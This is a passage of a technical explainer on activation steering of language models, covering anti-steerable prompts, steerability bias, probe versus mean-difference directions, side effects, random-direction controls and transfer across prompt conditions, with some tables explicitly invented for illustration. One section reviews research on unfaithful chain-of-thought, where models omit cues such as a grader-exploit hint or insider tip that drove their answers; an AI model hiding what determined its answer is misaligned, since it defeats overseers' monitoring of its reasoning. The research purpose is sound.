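The same formula gives a slope for a single prompt, and the average of these slopes equals the slope of the averaged curve. A prompt with a negative slope is anti-steerable. Braun and colleagues use a simpler definition, in which a prompt is anti-steerable if ΔL is negative at λ = 1. The two definitions can give different results when a curve bends, so a report should state which one it uses. For example, if L is −1.0 at λ = −1, 0 without steering and −0.2 at λ = 1, the slope is positive but ΔL at λ = 1 is negative.

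### A positive average with 40% of prompts reversed

Ten invented test prompts show what the mean leaves out.

| Prompt | L without steering | L at λ = 1 | ΔL | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.9 | +2.4 | Switches to the behaviour |
| 2 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 | None |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | +1.6 | None |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.7 | +1.3 | Switches to the behaviour |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.1 | +0.9 | None |
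| 6 | −2.2 | −1.6 | +0.6 | None |
| 7 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | Switches away |
| 8 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | None |
| 9 | 2.3 | 1.5 | −0.8 | None |
| 10 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −1.3 | Switches away |

Steering raises the mean logit difference by 0.60, from −0.34 to 0.26, but four of the ten prompts move the wrong way. The number of answers that show the behaviour stays at five, because two answers switch in each direction.

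Ten prompts are also too few to establish the mean effect. Its 95% t interval runs from −0.3 to 1.5, and the Wilson interval for the share of anti-steerable prompts runs from 17% to 69%. With 500 prompts and the same spread, the interval for the mean would be about 0.5 to 0.7 and the interval for the share about 36% to 44%. That would establish that the average effect is positive and that about 40% of prompts move the wrong way.

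Like pair accuracy, the share of anti-steerable prompts does not reflect the size of each change. A histogram of ΔL shows whether the reversals are large and whether they form a separate group.

### How often steering goes the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The datasets cover stated political and religious beliefs, personality traits and attitudes related to AI safety, and most have 1,000 questions that a language model wrote. The researchers used 40% of each dataset to compute the mean difference, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for testing.

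Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and every dataset had some negative ones. Most prompts clustered around the median slope when it was high, as in the dataset on a model's willingness to accept a neutral change to its goals. When the median was low, the prompts often fell into two groups, as they did in the myopia dataset. In some datasets, one group had negative slopes, and nearly half of the prompts were anti-steerable.

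The answer format explained part of the variance between prompts. In each dataset, "A" was the positive answer in half of the pairs and "B" in the other half, and "Yes" and "No" were split the same way where they were the options. Steering still worked better toward one option than the other. The model was generally easier to steer toward "Yes" than toward "No", but the favoured letter differed between datasets. In some datasets, the letter and the choice of "Yes" or "No" accounted for much of the variance, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

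Tan and colleagues call this a steerability bias and distinguish it from models' tendency to prefer one letter. A fixed preference for "A" shifts L by the same amount at every multiplier, so it doesn't change the slope. Recalibrating the model's answers therefore can't remove a steerability bias.

A simple model, not taken from the paper, shows how such a bias produces two groups. Suppose steering changes L by b + c when the positive answer is "A" and by b − c when it is "B". With b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the changes are +1.3 and −0.3. On a balanced test set, the mean change is +0.5, but half of the prompts are anti-steerable. If the positive answer were always "A", the same vector would show no reversals. The test prompts therefore need the same balance as the fitting pairs, and a report should give the mean change for each letter. Half the sum of the two means estimates b, the behaviour's part,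 and half their difference estimates c, the letter's part, as with the cosines of balanced pairs.

Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. The choice of layer is unlikely to be the cause, because a new search on the worst datasets found the same best layer for almost all of them. Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets were too small or too low in quality, that the model doesn't represent the behaviour as a direction, or that one label covers several behaviours. The same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the models' steerabilities. That suggests the cause lies largely in the questions, although both models could share a way of representing these behaviours.

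Braun and colleagues found the reversals described in the first section in a later test of this kind, with 500 prompts per behaviour. The logit difference rose on average, but about a third of the prompts moved the wrong way. A meaningless vector would reverse about half of the prompts on average, so a third is closer to chance than to reliable control. They also looked for geometric properties of the pairs that predict the share of prompts that reverse, as discussed in a later section.

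Both studies used multiple-choice questions from largely the same collection and included the same Llama model, so they don't count as independent replications. They do show that the mean alone is an inadequate summary of a steering effect.

### Why good reading does not ensure steering

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) break the effect of a small push into three factors. They measure a concept by the total probability P of the words that express it. Let r be a list with a 1 for each of these words and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the logits. Adding a small vector v then changes P by about

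ΔP ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation give each token a weight equal to its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the relative logits of likely tokens. It can be close to zero even for an excellent reading direction, if later layers don't use it. The second, responsiveness, equals √(P(1 − P)). It is 0.5 when P is one half but only about 0.1 when P is 1%, so a concept that is very unlikely in the current text is hard to promote. The third, alignment, is positive if the push favours the concept's words and negative if it favours other words.

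With only two possible answers, the product reduces to P(1 − P)ΔL. Alignment can then only be +1 or −1, and −1 means the prompt is anti-steerable. Using the logit difference removes the factor P(1 − P), which depends on how undecided the model was before steering.

Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Sensitivity to a push was concentrated in a few dozen effective dimensions, about 1% of the residual stream, and those dimensions changed with the text. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make the vector suppress its own concept. They also computed the best direction for promoting a concept in each text. In most models, the best directions for the same concept in two texts had a cosine below 0.2. A fixed vector can therefore help on one prompt and do harm on another, even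 if the model represents the concept in both.

Where the vector is added matters for the same reason. One of their prompts is "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". A direction for green has more than three times as much capacity at the last position as at earlier ones, but its alignment there is only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The predicted effect on the next word is 3.2 times larger at "green" than at the last position. A vector that fails at one position may therefore work at another.

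Shafran and Geva trained "causal probes" to find a direction that works for both detection and steering. These are linear classifiers whose weights have to stay within the 128 directions to which the model's output is most sensitive. Compared with ordinary probes, median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the median steering score rose by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. This suggests that ordinary probes use some information that helps detection but has little influence on the output. However, ordinary probes are a poor choice of steering direction, and causal probes often did no better than the usual choice, the mean difference, which needs no such training.

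### Comparing directions at equal side effect

Comparing a probe with a mean difference at the same length is unfair if one of them disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at an equal side effect instead, and they test a whole family of directions between the two. If Σ is the covariance of the activations within the positive and negative classes and v is the mean difference, the family is

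w(η) ∝ (Σ + ηI)⁻¹ v

scaled to length 1, where I is the identity matrix. A small η gives a discriminant, which corrects strongly for the noise in the activations. As η grows, the correction fades and w(η) approaches the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example from the section on overfitting, where v is (1, 0) and the noise correlation is 0.8, w(η) points along (1 + η, −0.8). It is 39 degrees from v at η = 0, 22 degrees at η = 1 and 4 degrees at η = 10.

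The natural unit for η is τ, the average variance of a coordinate within the classes, which is 1 in that example. Sadeghi and Becker used 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus the mean difference itself. They measured each direction in three steps:

1. **Reading.** They projected held-out texts on the direction and computed the AUC.
2. **Side effect.** They added the direction at six strengths while the model read 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. The side effect K is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering, which is zero if nothing changes.
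3. **Steering.** They measured the effect on held-out prompts at the same strengths, and estimated what it would be at a fixed value of K.

The fixed value is the side effect of the mean difference at one moderate strength. Because K grows roughly with the square of the strength, they interpolate in √K. Suppose a direction has an effect of 0.4 at K = 0.0010 and 0.8 at K = 0.0040. At K = 0.00225, √K is halfway between its values at those two points, so the estimated effect is 0.6.

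For truthfulness, the effect is the change in the log-probability of the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question relative to the most probable wrong one. For sentiment, the prompt is the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect is the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

In all three models, reading was best at or near η = τ, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest with η between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. In the matched version, Sadeghi and Becker removed most of the differences between the texts used for reading and those used for steering.

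| Concept | Model | Effect at η = τ: original texts | Effect at η = τ: matched texts | Best direction on new data: original texts | Best direction on new data: matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
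| Sentiment | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With the original texts, a direction near the best probe had only a fifth to two thirds of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness. For sentiment, an intermediate direction seemed to beat the mean difference by 27% to 56%, but most of that advantage disappeared with matched texts. The large ratios to the mean difference's effect on truthfulness in Gemma arose mainly because the mean difference steered poorly with matched texts. The mean difference is therefore a reasonable default for steering, even where it is a poor probe.

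Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers per model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best reading directions did. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference had almost no effect. The two ranges overlapped in four of the 59, which their criterion allowed. The count overstates the evidence, since neighbouring layers are similar and there are only three models and two concepts. But the pattern is consistent enough that a steering vector should not be chosen by its held-out AUC. It should be chosen by its measured steering effect on the prompts in the selection set.

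The gap between reading and steering may be smaller for other concepts. When the same authors steered models toward answering "I don't know", the direction chosen for reading worked about as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, but less well in Llama.

### When steering has no effect

A complete failure is harder to interpret than a weak effect. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that predict whether a model will answer a trivia question wrongly. They tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 questions. Then they added each model's direction at six strengths, three of them negative. No wrong answers became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

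The result shows that a predictive direction doesn't automatically correct errors, but it has several possible explanations. Detection was modest, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.73. Roy and colleagues added the vector at a single layer and a single position, just before the answer, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the direction or the intervention caused the failure. Steering toward truthfulness also can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and the smallest models answered only about one question in ten correctly.

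Two extra measurements help separate such explanations. The first is the share of answers that change at all, right or wrong. If it is near zero, the steering was too weak to test anything. The second is a positive control, a vector already known to steer the same model, added at the same layer and position. If the positive control fails too, the problem is in the intervention.

It is fairer to test steering on an outcome the model can produce. Sadeghi and Becker asked their three models 4,000 factual questions and steered them toward "I don't know". Among wrong answers that the models rarely repeated when asked again, the abstention rate rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering corrected few wrong answers.

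### Random directions and negative multipliers

Any sufficiently strong push changes some answers, so the effect of v should be compared with the effect of directions unrelated to the behaviour. In the abstention experiment, random directions with the same side effect raised abstention by 7, 9 and 1 points, far less than the 44, 30 and 18 points for the mean difference. Among errors where the model had given the right answer at least once in five further attempts, steering toward "I don't know" corrected 11%, 3% and 3%, while random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Without this control, the 11% in Llama might have been mistaken for recovered knowledge. With 33 to 71 such questions per model, it more likely reflects nearly tied answers.

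When Cho and colleagues steered with a direction for correct answers, their controls were a random direction and the part of that random direction orthogonal to the steering vector, scaled to the same length. They report that steering shifted the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points, but they give this figure for six models in the abstract and for Qwen2 7B alone in the introduction.

These two controls are almost the same vector, because a random direction is already nearly perpendicular to v. A stricter orthogonal control is the mean difference for an unrelated concept, with its component along v removed and the remainder scaled to the length of v. Like the random concepts in the previous section, this control lies along axes on which real prompts differ.

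Random directions of equal length are also too easy to beat. Shafran and Geva found that mean differences had 90% more capacity than random directions of the same length. The side effect grows with the square of capacity, so a random direction would have a little over a quarter of the mean difference's side effect. A stricter test lengthens the random direction until both have the same side effect on neutral text. Both tests are worth reporting, because the equal-length test shows whether the direction matters at all, and the stricter one shows whether v does more than disturb the model.

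As with reading, the steering test needs more than one random direction for comparison. A vector that has a larger effect than all 19 random directions tested has a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. The comparison should include the share of anti-steerable prompts as well as the mean change.

Negative multipliers provide another control. If v carries the behaviour, subtracting it should have the opposite effect to adding it. If both changes have the same sign, the likely cause is a general disturbance. For an average outcome y, which can be a logit difference or a probability, the two parts are

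directional part = (y(λ) − y(−λ)) / 2

common part = (y(λ) + y(−λ)) / 2 − y(0)

Panickssery and colleagues measured probabilities for myopia of 0.44, 0.49 and 0.66 at λ = −1, 0 and 1 (see the first section), so the directional part is 0.11 and the common part is 0.06. For sycophancy, the probabilities were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, which give a directional part of 0.02 and a common part of −0.05. The sycophancy vector mostly lowered the probability, whether it was added or subtracted.

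Steerability measures only the part of the effect that changes sign with the multiplier, because the part that is the same for both signs cancels when the multipliers are symmetric. The slope for sycophancy would therefore be positive, even though adding the vector reduced the behaviour. Anyone who plans to use only positive multipliers should report the effect at those multipliers separately.

### Side effects, fluency and free text

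A steering vector can change many other behaviours along with the intended one. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, computed vectors for 67 behaviours in each of three models. They had the models write free-text responses to 96 prompts, with four samples at each of five steering strengths, and a separate language model scored every response on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a line to the scores against steering strength, the free-text equivalent of measuring steerability.

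Between 47 and 52 of the 67 vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. Each of these also changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours, so 33% to 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007. The medians are somewhat inflated because the experiment couldn't detect effects below about 0.10, but the gap between them and the random directions is too wide for this to explain.

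Many vectors also made the model more elaborate or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. A myopia vector that shortens answers could therefore look successful if the judge mistakes brevity for impatience. Recording the length of each text and scoring a few unrelated behaviours would reveal this. Comparing vectors cannot replace these checks, since the cosine between two vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. Some side effects even had opposite signs depending on which of two behaviours was steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

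The judge also has to score fluency, because a strong enough push produces repetitive or broken text that may still be full of words related to the concept. Ong and colleagues kept each vector below the strength at which the text degenerated. Shafran and Geva instead combined the two scores, each scaled from 0 to 1, in a harmonic mean:

score = 2 × concept × fluency / (concept + fluency)

Under the harmonic mean, a text with 0.9 for the concept and 0.2 for fluency scores 0.33, while one with 0.6 and 0.7 scores 0.65. Reporting both components alongside the combined score shows whether a low score comes from weak steering or damaged text. Shafran and Geva used cross-validation over their 16 prompts to choose the steering strength with the best score.

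As long as the text stays fluent, steering mostly shifts probability between words that were already likely. In one set of experiments, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were most likely without steering. A test prompt on which the behaviour is nearly impossible will therefore show little effect, however good the vector is. Ong and colleagues used six kinds of prompt, from coding requests to complaints, so that each behaviour had a chance to appear.

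Tan and colleagues consider free text the most important setting. They used multiple choice because its outcome is objective and earlier work found that the two formats generally agree. But this agreement needs checking for each vector, since a bias toward "A" or "Yes" can affect a multiple-choice score without affecting an open answer. For the myopia vector, one could remove the options from 100 held-out questions and sample several answers to each at λ = −1, 0 and 1, and with random vectors. The judge should score the answers in random order, with no indication of which vector produced them. As with paraphrases, the bootstrap should resample whole questions.

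## Transfer to new kinds of prompt

A random split tests a vector only on new questions of the same kind, even if it keeps paraphrases together. The test questions have the same template, answer format and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) as the questions used to fit the vector, and probably share many phrases with them. A vector that depends on any of these will still pass.

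### A ladder of harder tests

Harder tests change one of these features at a time.

| What is new | Example for the myopia vector | What a sharp drop may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Other sums and delays in the same template | The vector overfits the fitting questions |
| Wording | The same choices in another writer's words | It depends on set phrases |
| Template or answer format | "Yes" and "No" for "A" and "B", or an open answer | It depends on the answer token |
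| Topic | Food or sleep in place of money | It represents money more than impatience |
| System prompt | An instruction to plan for the long term | It works only from the model's usual starting point |
| Dataset | Questions on self-control from another source | Any of the above |

The order is rough, because a new answer format can hurt transfer more than a new topic does. Changing one feature at a time shows what the vector depends on. A new dataset changes several features at once, which makes a failure harder to explain, but it comes closest to real use.

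Tan and colleagues add a theoretical reason to test vectors on new kinds of prompt. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so a vector's success on prompts close to those used to fit it is only evidence of local linearity. The stronger claim that the model represents a behaviour as the same direction everywhere requires the vector to work on distant prompts too.

### The table of fitting and test conditions

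When there are several conditions, one can fit a vector in each and test every vector in all of them. The steerabilities below are invented. Each is the slope of the mean logit difference against the multiplier.

| Fitted on | Tested on plain questions | Tested on Yes/No answers | Tested under a discouraging system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Yes/No answers | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
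| Discouraging system prompt | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.40 |

The plain vector's slope falls from 1.00 to 0.30 under the system prompt, which looks like poor transfer. But the vector fitted under that system prompt reaches only 0.40 there, so the condition itself is hard to steer. Tan and colleagues therefore divide by the result of the test condition's own vector, and call the ratio relative steerability:

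s_rel(A → B) = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B)

Here s(v_A, B) is the steerability of the vector from condition A on test prompts from condition B. For the plain vector, the ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 under the system prompt and −0.20/0.50 = −0.40 with Yes/No answers. The table has to include the sign, because a slope of −0.20 recorded as 0.20 would look like partial success.

The ratio also makes columns comparable when their units differ, such as logits for multiple choice and a judge's ratings for open answers. But it measures only transfer, so a vector with a ratio of 1 may still be of little use if the condition's own vector barely works.

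Three precautions keep the ratio meaningful:

- **Equal lengths.** A vector that is 1.5 times as long has about 1.5 times the slope at the same multiplier. Tan and colleagues rescale every vector to the length of the one from the unmodified prompts.
- **A minimum for the denominator.** When the test condition's own slope is close to zero, the ratio is mostly noise. Tan and colleagues leave out cases where it is below 0.25.
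- **One split of the questions for all conditions.** Otherwise the vector from condition A has already seen the test questions of condition B.

As in any comparison of two directions, a bootstrap of the ratio should compute both slopes on the same resample of questions.

### Instructions in the system and user prompt

Tan and colleagues tested transfer across system prompts with their 40 datasets. For each behaviour, they wrote one instruction that encourages it and one that discourages it, and put the instruction either in the system prompt or before the question. For myopia, the encouraging instruction describes the model as short-sighted, particularly in planning. The unmodified condition has only a standard system prompt to give helpful, honest and concise answers.

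They examined four shifts. In two, the vector comes from the unmodified prompts and the test prompts include a user instruction for or against the behaviour. In the other two, which are harsher, the vector comes from prompts with a system prompt that encourages the behaviour and the test prompts include a user instruction that discourages it, or the reverse.

Vectors that worked in the condition they were fitted in mostly worked in the others. Across datasets and shifts, the rank correlation between steerability inside and outside the fitting condition was 0.89 in Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.69 in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. A rank correlation doesn't measure how much of the effect remains, since it would be 1 even if every slope fell by half. On average, slopes were lower outside the fitting condition, particularly in Qwen, and the drop was far larger for some datasets than for others. The ranking of behaviours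 by steerability was also less similar between the two models under a shift (0.59) than without one (0.77).

Steering vectors transferred better between conditions in which the unsteered model behaved similarly. Tan and colleagues measured the gap between the model's mean logit differences in two conditions and compared it with relative steerability. The rank correlation was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen, so the gap accounts for about 7% of the variation in ranks in Llama and 21% in Qwen. The relationship is weak, but it is still a problem because people usually want to steer a model toward something it doesn't already do.

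The design can't show why the gap matters. An instruction against myopia adds text to the prompt and moves the model's starting point, and either change could weaken the vector. Comparing this instruction with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would separate the two causes, because the irrelevant sentence would add text without moving the starting point much.

Reading the instructions can also reveal errors. For the belief that AI is not an existential threat, the encouraging prompt in the paper's list tells the model that AI very likely is one, so the two instructions appear to be swapped. One swap among 40 datasets hardly affects the correlations, but in a study of one behaviour it would reverse the labels of the conditions.

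All of these tests kept the multiple-choice format and drew on the same collections of questions. The results are encouraging for transfer to prompts with different instructions, but they don't show whether the vectors transfer to other kinds of new prompt.

### Vectors for chain-of-thought faithfulness

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) ran a wider test in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and it is unfaithful if it omits something that determined the answer. Nguyen and colleagues gave each multiple-choice question a cue pointing to a wrong option, then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the cue. The four cues were the opinion of a Stanford professor, a block of metadata, a hint about how to exploit the grader, and an improper insider tip.

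The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), and the models were Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The professor cue was tested on all three datasets, and the other cues only on GPQA. Each main vector was the mean activation over responses that mentioned the cue minus the mean over responses that didn't, scaled to length 5. The outcome was the share of responses that began to mention the cue under steering minus the share that stopped.

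In its own condition, steering worked consistently only in Gemma 3 12B. These are the results for that model with the professor cue:

| Dataset | Layer | Began to mention the cue | Stopped mentioning it | Net change | Cosine with the MMLU vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 3 | 13% | 3% | +10 points | 0.04 |
| GPQA | 15 | 22% | 16% | +6 points | 0.78 |
| MMLU | 10 | 29% | 3% | +26 points | 1 |

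Nguyen and colleagues found that the choice of vector made little difference to the result. For every combination in which the fitting and test conditions differed, they compared the vector's effect with the effect each condition's own vector had on that condition. The correlation with the test condition's own effect was 0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets, compared with only 0.11 and 0.22 for the fitting condition's own effect. In Qwen, vectors from BBH and MMLU had no positive effect on their own datasets but did on GPQA. A single vector fitted on all three datasets raised the rate in Gemma 3 12B by 15 points across the combined test questions, close to the 14-point weighted average of the three separate results.

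Part of the high correlation is an artefact, because a transferred vector and the condition's own vector are tested on the same questions and compared with the same unsteered responses. If the unsteered model mentions the cue unusually rarely on those questions, both effects look large. Nguyen and colleagues split the test questions in half and measured one effect on each half. The correlations fell to 0.41 across cues and 0.75 across datasets. Smaller samples also lower a correlation. After correcting for this, Nguyen and colleagues found both results consistent with a perfect correlation, though the correction is imprecise for the cues. The same precaution applies to any table that uses the test condition's own vector for comparison.

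A more basic weakness of the cue results is that there was little effect to transfer. Based on the reported shares and sample sizes, only the insider tip in Gemma 3 12B, at +18 points, has a 95% interval entirely above zero for its own vector, out of 12 combinations of model and cue on GPQA. The evidence for transfer therefore comes mainly from Gemma 3 12B and the change of dataset.

Even there, it isn't clear that the content of the vector produced the effect. On MMLU the net change was 28, 26 and 28 points at strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, so tripling the strength did not increase the effect. The push was also small. At the layer where Sadeghi and Becker measured this model, a typical coordinate had a standard deviation of 60 to 85, so a push of length 5 would be less than a tenth of a standard deviation along a typical axis. This comparison is rough because scales differ between layers.

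An effect that depends on neither the strength nor the source of the vector could come from some other difference between steered and unsteered runs. Simply disturbing the model is unlikely to explain the MMLU result, since that should make about as many responses stop mentioning the cue as start. Steering with random directions of the same length would settle this, but the paper doesn't list that experiment.

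Cosine similarity between vectors predicted transfer poorly. The BBH vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the MMLU vector but still raised acknowledgement on MMLU. In Qwen, the vectors from the three datasets had cosines of 0.33 to 0.46, but steering had no effect on two of the datasets. Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient descent to train some vectors to produce responses that mention the specific cue, and others to produce a general resolution to consider any hints. For the professor cue on GPQA, these vectors were almost perpendicular to the mean-difference vectors in all three models, with absolute cosines of at most 0.04. Their effects were similar, and on MMLU all the methods had effects between +24 and +28 points in Gemma 3 12B.

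Some of the cosines are low because the vectors come from different layers. Nguyen and colleagues picked a layer separately for each condition, ranging from 3 to 41 in Gemma 3 12B, and most of the vectors that matched no others came from very early layers. Later layers can turn one direction into another, so vectors from layers 3 and 10 may have the same effect without being parallel. At a common layer, vectors for the four cues had average cosines of 0.88, 0.71 and 0.88 in the three models. But those vectors came from template responses written by the researchers, and a shared template by itself raises cosines.

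### Seven prompt types with similar effects

Braun and colleagues took all their vectors from layer 13 of the same model, so differences between layers can't explain the cosines they found. Each prompt used one or more of three elements: an answer letter already filled in, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five worked examples that show it or its opposite. This gives seven types of prompt, because the positive and negative prompts would be identical if they used none of the elements.

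Vectors from prompt types with the answer filled in had cosine similarities of 0.25 to 0.86 with one another, and those from types without it had similarities of 0.32 to 0.44. The lowest similarities, down to 0.07, were between the two groups. Braun and colleagues suggest that the groups differ because the model only has to continue the text when the answer letter is filled in, but still has to choose an answer when it isn't, which takes different computations.

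All seven prompt types shifted the average logit difference toward the behaviour, and none was clearly best. However, the difference moved the wrong way on 29% to 43% of the prompts, depending on the type. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, some types had a negative average effect. Behaviours that responded well to one type tended to respond well to the others, as Braun also reports in his thesis.

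The test prompts all had the same format, so the experiment shows only that vectors fitted under several conditions work under one test condition. It didn't test whether the seven vectors would remain interchangeable on open answers or a new topic.

A short calculation, not from the paper, shows how such different vectors can steer equally well. For a small push, the change in a prompt's logit difference is the dot product of the vector with a gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the logit difference to each coordinate. Let g_B be the average gradient over the prompts of condition B. Then

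s(v, B) ≈ g_B · v

s_rel(A → B) ≈ (g_B · v_A) / (g_B · v_B)

Neither formula includes the cosine between v_A and v_B. Suppose activations have three coordinates and only the first affects the answer, so g_B is (1, 0, 0).

| Vector | Effect | Cosine with v_A |
|---|---|---|
| v_A = (0.3, 0.95, 0) | +0.3 | 1 |
| v_B = (0.3, 0, 0.95) | +0.3 | 0.09 |
| v_C = (−0.3, 0.95, 0) | −0.3 | 0.82 |

The vector that is almost perpendicular to v_A has the same effect as v_A, while the one that looks similar to v_A has the opposite effect. The vectors from the seven prompt types could be like v_A and v_B, each with a modest component that affects the choice and a larger one that reflects the recording position, the instruction or the examples.

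If that is right, averaging the vectors should help. If seven vectors of length 1 have equal effects and an average pairwise cosine of 0.4, their mean has the same effect but a length of 0.70, so after rescaling to length 1 it steers 43% more strongly. The gain comes from cancelling components that don't affect the measured answer but may well affect other things the model writes.

### Whether behaviour can identify the direction

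Venkatesh and Kurapath turn this freedom into a theorem. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from multiples of it, has the same effect on the output for every prompt and strength. With J again as the matrix that converts small changes in the activation into changes in the logits, steering with strength α gives

logits with steering ≈ logits without steering + αJv

If a nonzero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The same holds for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

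The proposition explicitly assumes that the model's functions are smooth enough for the linear approximation, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the behaviour, and that J has a rank of at least 1, so that steering can have an effect. The proof also requires the rank of J to be smaller than the number of coordinates, d, because otherwise no such v₀ exists. This isn't guaranteed with a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens and a few thousand coordinates. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that the effective rank is much lower, which makes the equivalence approximate.

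The proof has a second gap that matters for transfer, which is that it treats J as a single matrix although J depends on the prompt. The definition requires equal effects on all prompts, so v₀ has to be inert for every one of them. Shafran and Geva found that the output is sensitive to only a few dozen dimensions, but that these change with the text. If each prompt had 40 sensitive dimensions and no two prompts shared any, 100 prompts would cover 4,000 of the 4,096 dimensions in a model like Llama 2 7B. The sensitive dimensions of real prompts overlap a lot, so many directions probably stay nearly inert, but each new kind of prompt can still separate vectors that looked equivalent before.

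The experiments don't establish how large the inert space is. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate it from how activations vary over 200 prompts, and acknowledge they haven't verified that their estimate matches the null space of J. Two hundred activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so by this method at least 95% of 4,096 dimensions would look inert in any model.

Their test on the logits is more direct. They added to v a random orthogonal vector of the same length and measured how far the logits moved. The random vector had a substantial effect. In Qwen2.5 3B, the logits moved 85% to 105% as far as v itself had moved them, and in Llama 3.1 8B, 54% to 84% as far.

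Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion, because replacing v with a random vector moved the logits even further. But replacing v both removes its effect and adds the effect of the new vector. For formality in Llama, v moved the logits by 119 and the orthogonal vector moved them by 64. If those two changes are perpendicular, replacing one vector with the other should move the logits by √(119² + 64²) = 135. The measured distance was 137, so the comparison gives no evidence that the orthogonal vectors were special.

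In their multi-environment test, Venkatesh and Kurapath checked whether v and the orthogonally perturbed vector remain equivalent when the prompts change. They fitted v on one set of prompts, then compared texts steered with each vector on similar prompts, on new topics and in new genres. They measured the gap by Cohen's d and, in their main test, had treated values below 0.2 as equivalent. Most gaps were in the range they call small, and none grew dramatically when the topic or genre changed. For truthfulness and agreeableness, however, d was about 0.7 on prompts similar to those used for fitting. They attribute this to noisy scoring of abstract traits, but noisier scores make d smaller for a given difference in means.

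Even a perfect result would not have shown transfer, because d would also be close to zero if v stopped working on new topics. Texts steered with v and with the perturbed vector would then both resemble unsteered text. Something like this may have happened in the tests of formality, politeness and humour, where the orthogonal vector alone scored between 95% and 102% as high as v. According to the theorem, an inert vector should have no effect on its own. The most likely explanation is that the scores were near their ceiling or that v had little effect on them.

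The core of the theorem does not depend on these experiments. A multiple-choice test is also far less demanding than the theorem's definition of equivalence, because it measures only one logit difference per prompt. A much wider range of vectors can therefore get equal scores on such a test.

### What the cosine between conditions can tell

A high cosine between v_A and v_B is useful evidence of transfer if both vectors come from the same layer and token position. If both have length 1, their cosine is r, and the component of v_B perpendicular to v_A is unrelated to g_B, then v_B should have about r times the effect of v_A. At r = 0.95, that is a loss of about 5%.

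That isn't a guarantee. Let a be the cosine between v_A and g_B. In the worst case, v_B has the opposite effect unless

a > √(1 − r²)

The threshold is 0.31 for r = 0.95 and 0.51 for r = 0.86. Many steering vectors may fall below it, since the directions that affect an answer make up a small part of the space. The worst case is most plausible when the conditions differ in something that directly affects the answer, such as which letter or word indicates the behaviour.

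A low cosine is much less informative because it has several possible causes. There may be too few fitting pairs, which the split-half cosine within each condition would reveal. The vectors may come from different layers or recording positions, or the instructions and examples may leave a trace in the vector without affecting the answer. The model may also actually represent the behaviour differently in the two conditions. Only this last cause threatens transfer, and the cosine doesn't distinguish it from the others.

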